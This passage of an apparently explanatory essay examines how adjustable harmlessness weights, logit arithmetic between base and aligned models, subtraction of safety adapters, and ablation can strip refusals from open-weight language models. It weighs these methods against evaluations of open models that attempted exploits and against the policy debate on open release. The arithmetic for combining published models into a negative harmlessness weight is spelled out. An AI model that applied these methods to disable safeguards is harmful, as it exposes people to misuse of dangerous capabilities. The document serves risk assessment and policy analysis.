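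Consider a developer that publishes a base model but hosts the aligned version. If the list shows only "refuse" and "hedge", an attacker could assume that "comply" has the same probability as "hedge", 0.08, instead of its true 0.02. The formula with $\alpha = 0.5$ then gives a 65% chance of complying. This is less than the 79% with full information but more than the base model's 50%. (With only three tokens the attacker could work out the missing value exactly, but in a real vocabulary thousands of tokens share the remainder.)

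This attack would need at least one request per token, which makes it slow and easy for a provider to notice. It also doesn't work against a model whose base version is private, unless the provider offers several settings. A provider of a steerable system can remove most of the vulnerability by returning only text.

### Why the limits fail on downloaded weights

Someone who downloads the models also runs the software that combines them on their own computer, so they can set the harmlessness weight below any minimum in the official interface. A licence can forbid negative weights, but the developer cannot see which weights people use.

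A developer can still choose how much of the steerable system to publish. Liu and colleagues suggest using the mixtures to find a good penalty and then retraining a model at that value, mainly to avoid running two models. This would also let the developer publish only the retrained model and keep the components private. Similarly, *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets the weights of the objectives during training, so each model has one fixed balance between them.

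Publishing several such models with different weights makes the harmlessness weight adjustable again. Suppose model A has weights of 0.2 for helpfulness and 0.8 for harmlessness, and model B has 0.6 and 0.4. If both reached the ideal optimum for their weights, $\pi_B^3/\pi_A^2$ would have a helpfulness weight of $3 \times 0.6 - 2 \times 0.2 = 1.4$ and a harmlessness weight of $3 \times 0.4 - 2 \times 0.8 = -0.4$. Real training only approximates this, but the difference between strict and relaxed versions still reveals a direction that can't be found from a single release.

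A separate safety adapter makes the direction even easier to see. Lowet and Kurzeja's adapter has about 426,000 parameters, while the model it modifies has 4 billion, and anyone with the file can set $\alpha$ to zero or below. Merging the adapter into the weights before release would hide it from casual users, but anyone with the original weights could recover it by subtraction.

A model's large size gives some practical protection against the removal of its refusals. Logit arithmetic with two full-sized copies of the largest open models would need twice the hardware of one copy, and few people can run even one. Ablation and fine-tuning produce a single altered model, so they are usually cheaper ways to stop refusals. However, the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, from July 2026, describes ablation at the largest scale as uncertain and often damaging to the model. Most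 published tests of ablation used models with fewer than 100 billion parameters, so they can't confirm or refute this.

### The argument over open release

Zhou and colleagues conclude that people should reconsider the open release of language models, even safety-aligned ones. They were responding to the claim in Meta's Llama 2 paper that open release, done safely, would benefit society on balance. They argue that publishing a strong base model together with its aligned version gives people the means to reverse the alignment, and that a method that needs no training spreads easily.

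Arditi and colleagues are less concerned about their own method. They accept that ablation makes it slightly easier to remove an open model's refusals, but do not think it substantially changes the risk of releasing one, since fine-tuning could already remove them. They add that misuse could become a serious risk as models improve.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Arditi and colleagues ask what their method adds to the older attacks, while Zhou and colleagues ask whether to release the models at all. The evidence mostly favours Arditi and colleagues on the first, narrower question. The same reasoning applies to adjustable harmlessness weights, because a well-prompted base model already comes close to emulated disalignment on harmful requests.

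If a new attack on an open model adds no risk because the safeguards were already easy to remove, then those safeguards were never a good reason to think the release was safe. Developers should therefore judge an open model by what it can do without its safeguards.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, which was probably the most capable open-weight model when the Chinese developer Z.ai released it in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but never refused in ten tasks that required building a working exploit. The model also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the US models did. CAISI calls these results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tested only prompts and users can remove refusals by other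 means. It did not test a version with refusals removed, so how much easier misuse would become is unknown.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Safeguards barely hindered its hacking tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused, and AISI asked again. Removing refusals would have barely helped an attacker with these tasks, because there were so few.

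Since 2024, models' capabilities have changed more than the attacks. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K3 soon overtook both. In CAISI's evaluation, it scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for known flaws, compared with 21.4% for GLM-5.2 and 57.2% for Anthropic's closed Claude Mythos Preview. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, and Moonshot has since published the weights. Arditi and colleagues had qualified their judgement by saying that models might become much more capable, and this has now largely happened for hacking.

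By contrast, MLex's *UK testing finds text-based AI models offer little help for fraud, cybercrime* (2026) reports that AISI tested 14 models on long tasks that imitate real fraud and found that text models gave little practical help. Open models without refusals still posed more risk than closed models with safeguards. An adjustable harmlessness weight matters most when the model has a dangerous skill that people can't easily get elsewhere.

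Policy analysts call this extra danger marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as the risk to society that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Tse and colleagues propose scaling precautions to marginal risk. Models that exceed the closed frontier would get the most intensive testing, outside audits and monitoring after release, while models well below it would need only light measures.

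In August 2025, OpenAI found that its open model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on practical knowledge relevant to biological weapons, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). Releasing it was much riskier than offering the closed model, which has monitoring and other safeguards, but the marginal risk looked small because other open models of the time scored about the same.

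Developers who repeat this comparison for each release can miss the cumulative increase. If each release is 10% more capable than the last open model, ten releases multiply capability by about 2.6, though each adds little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that small increases can add up. A fixed limit on dangerous capability, measured with refusals removed, would not rise with each release.

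Adjustable refusal also has many legitimate uses. Vulnerability researchers need models that don't refuse ordinary security work, and other users want fewer refusals of harmless questions. Lowet and Kurzeja used an abliterated 27-billion-parameter Qwen model as the attacker when testing their defence. Zhou and colleagues suggest that emulated disalignment could generate harmful examples for safety training. Few of these uses need a negative weight, and a host could support most of them for approved users. But hosting cannot replace everything open weights provide. AISI cites private use with no data returned to the developer, models that a provider cannot withdraw, and safety research that requires access to the weights. In an August 2025 post, it also credited open models with making the market less concentrated.

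The case for restricting a release is therefore strongest for the few models that are among the most capable at a dangerous skill, and weak for the small models on which researchers developed most of these methods. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* notes that UK and US government bodies regard restricting open release as one of the strongest safeguards, but that there is no clear process for deciding when to use it.

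Such a process could act on the results of tests on altered models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls for developers to evaluate how dangerous a model becomes after deliberate tampering. For a steerable system, the evaluation should include every contrast between the published models, at both negative and positive weights.
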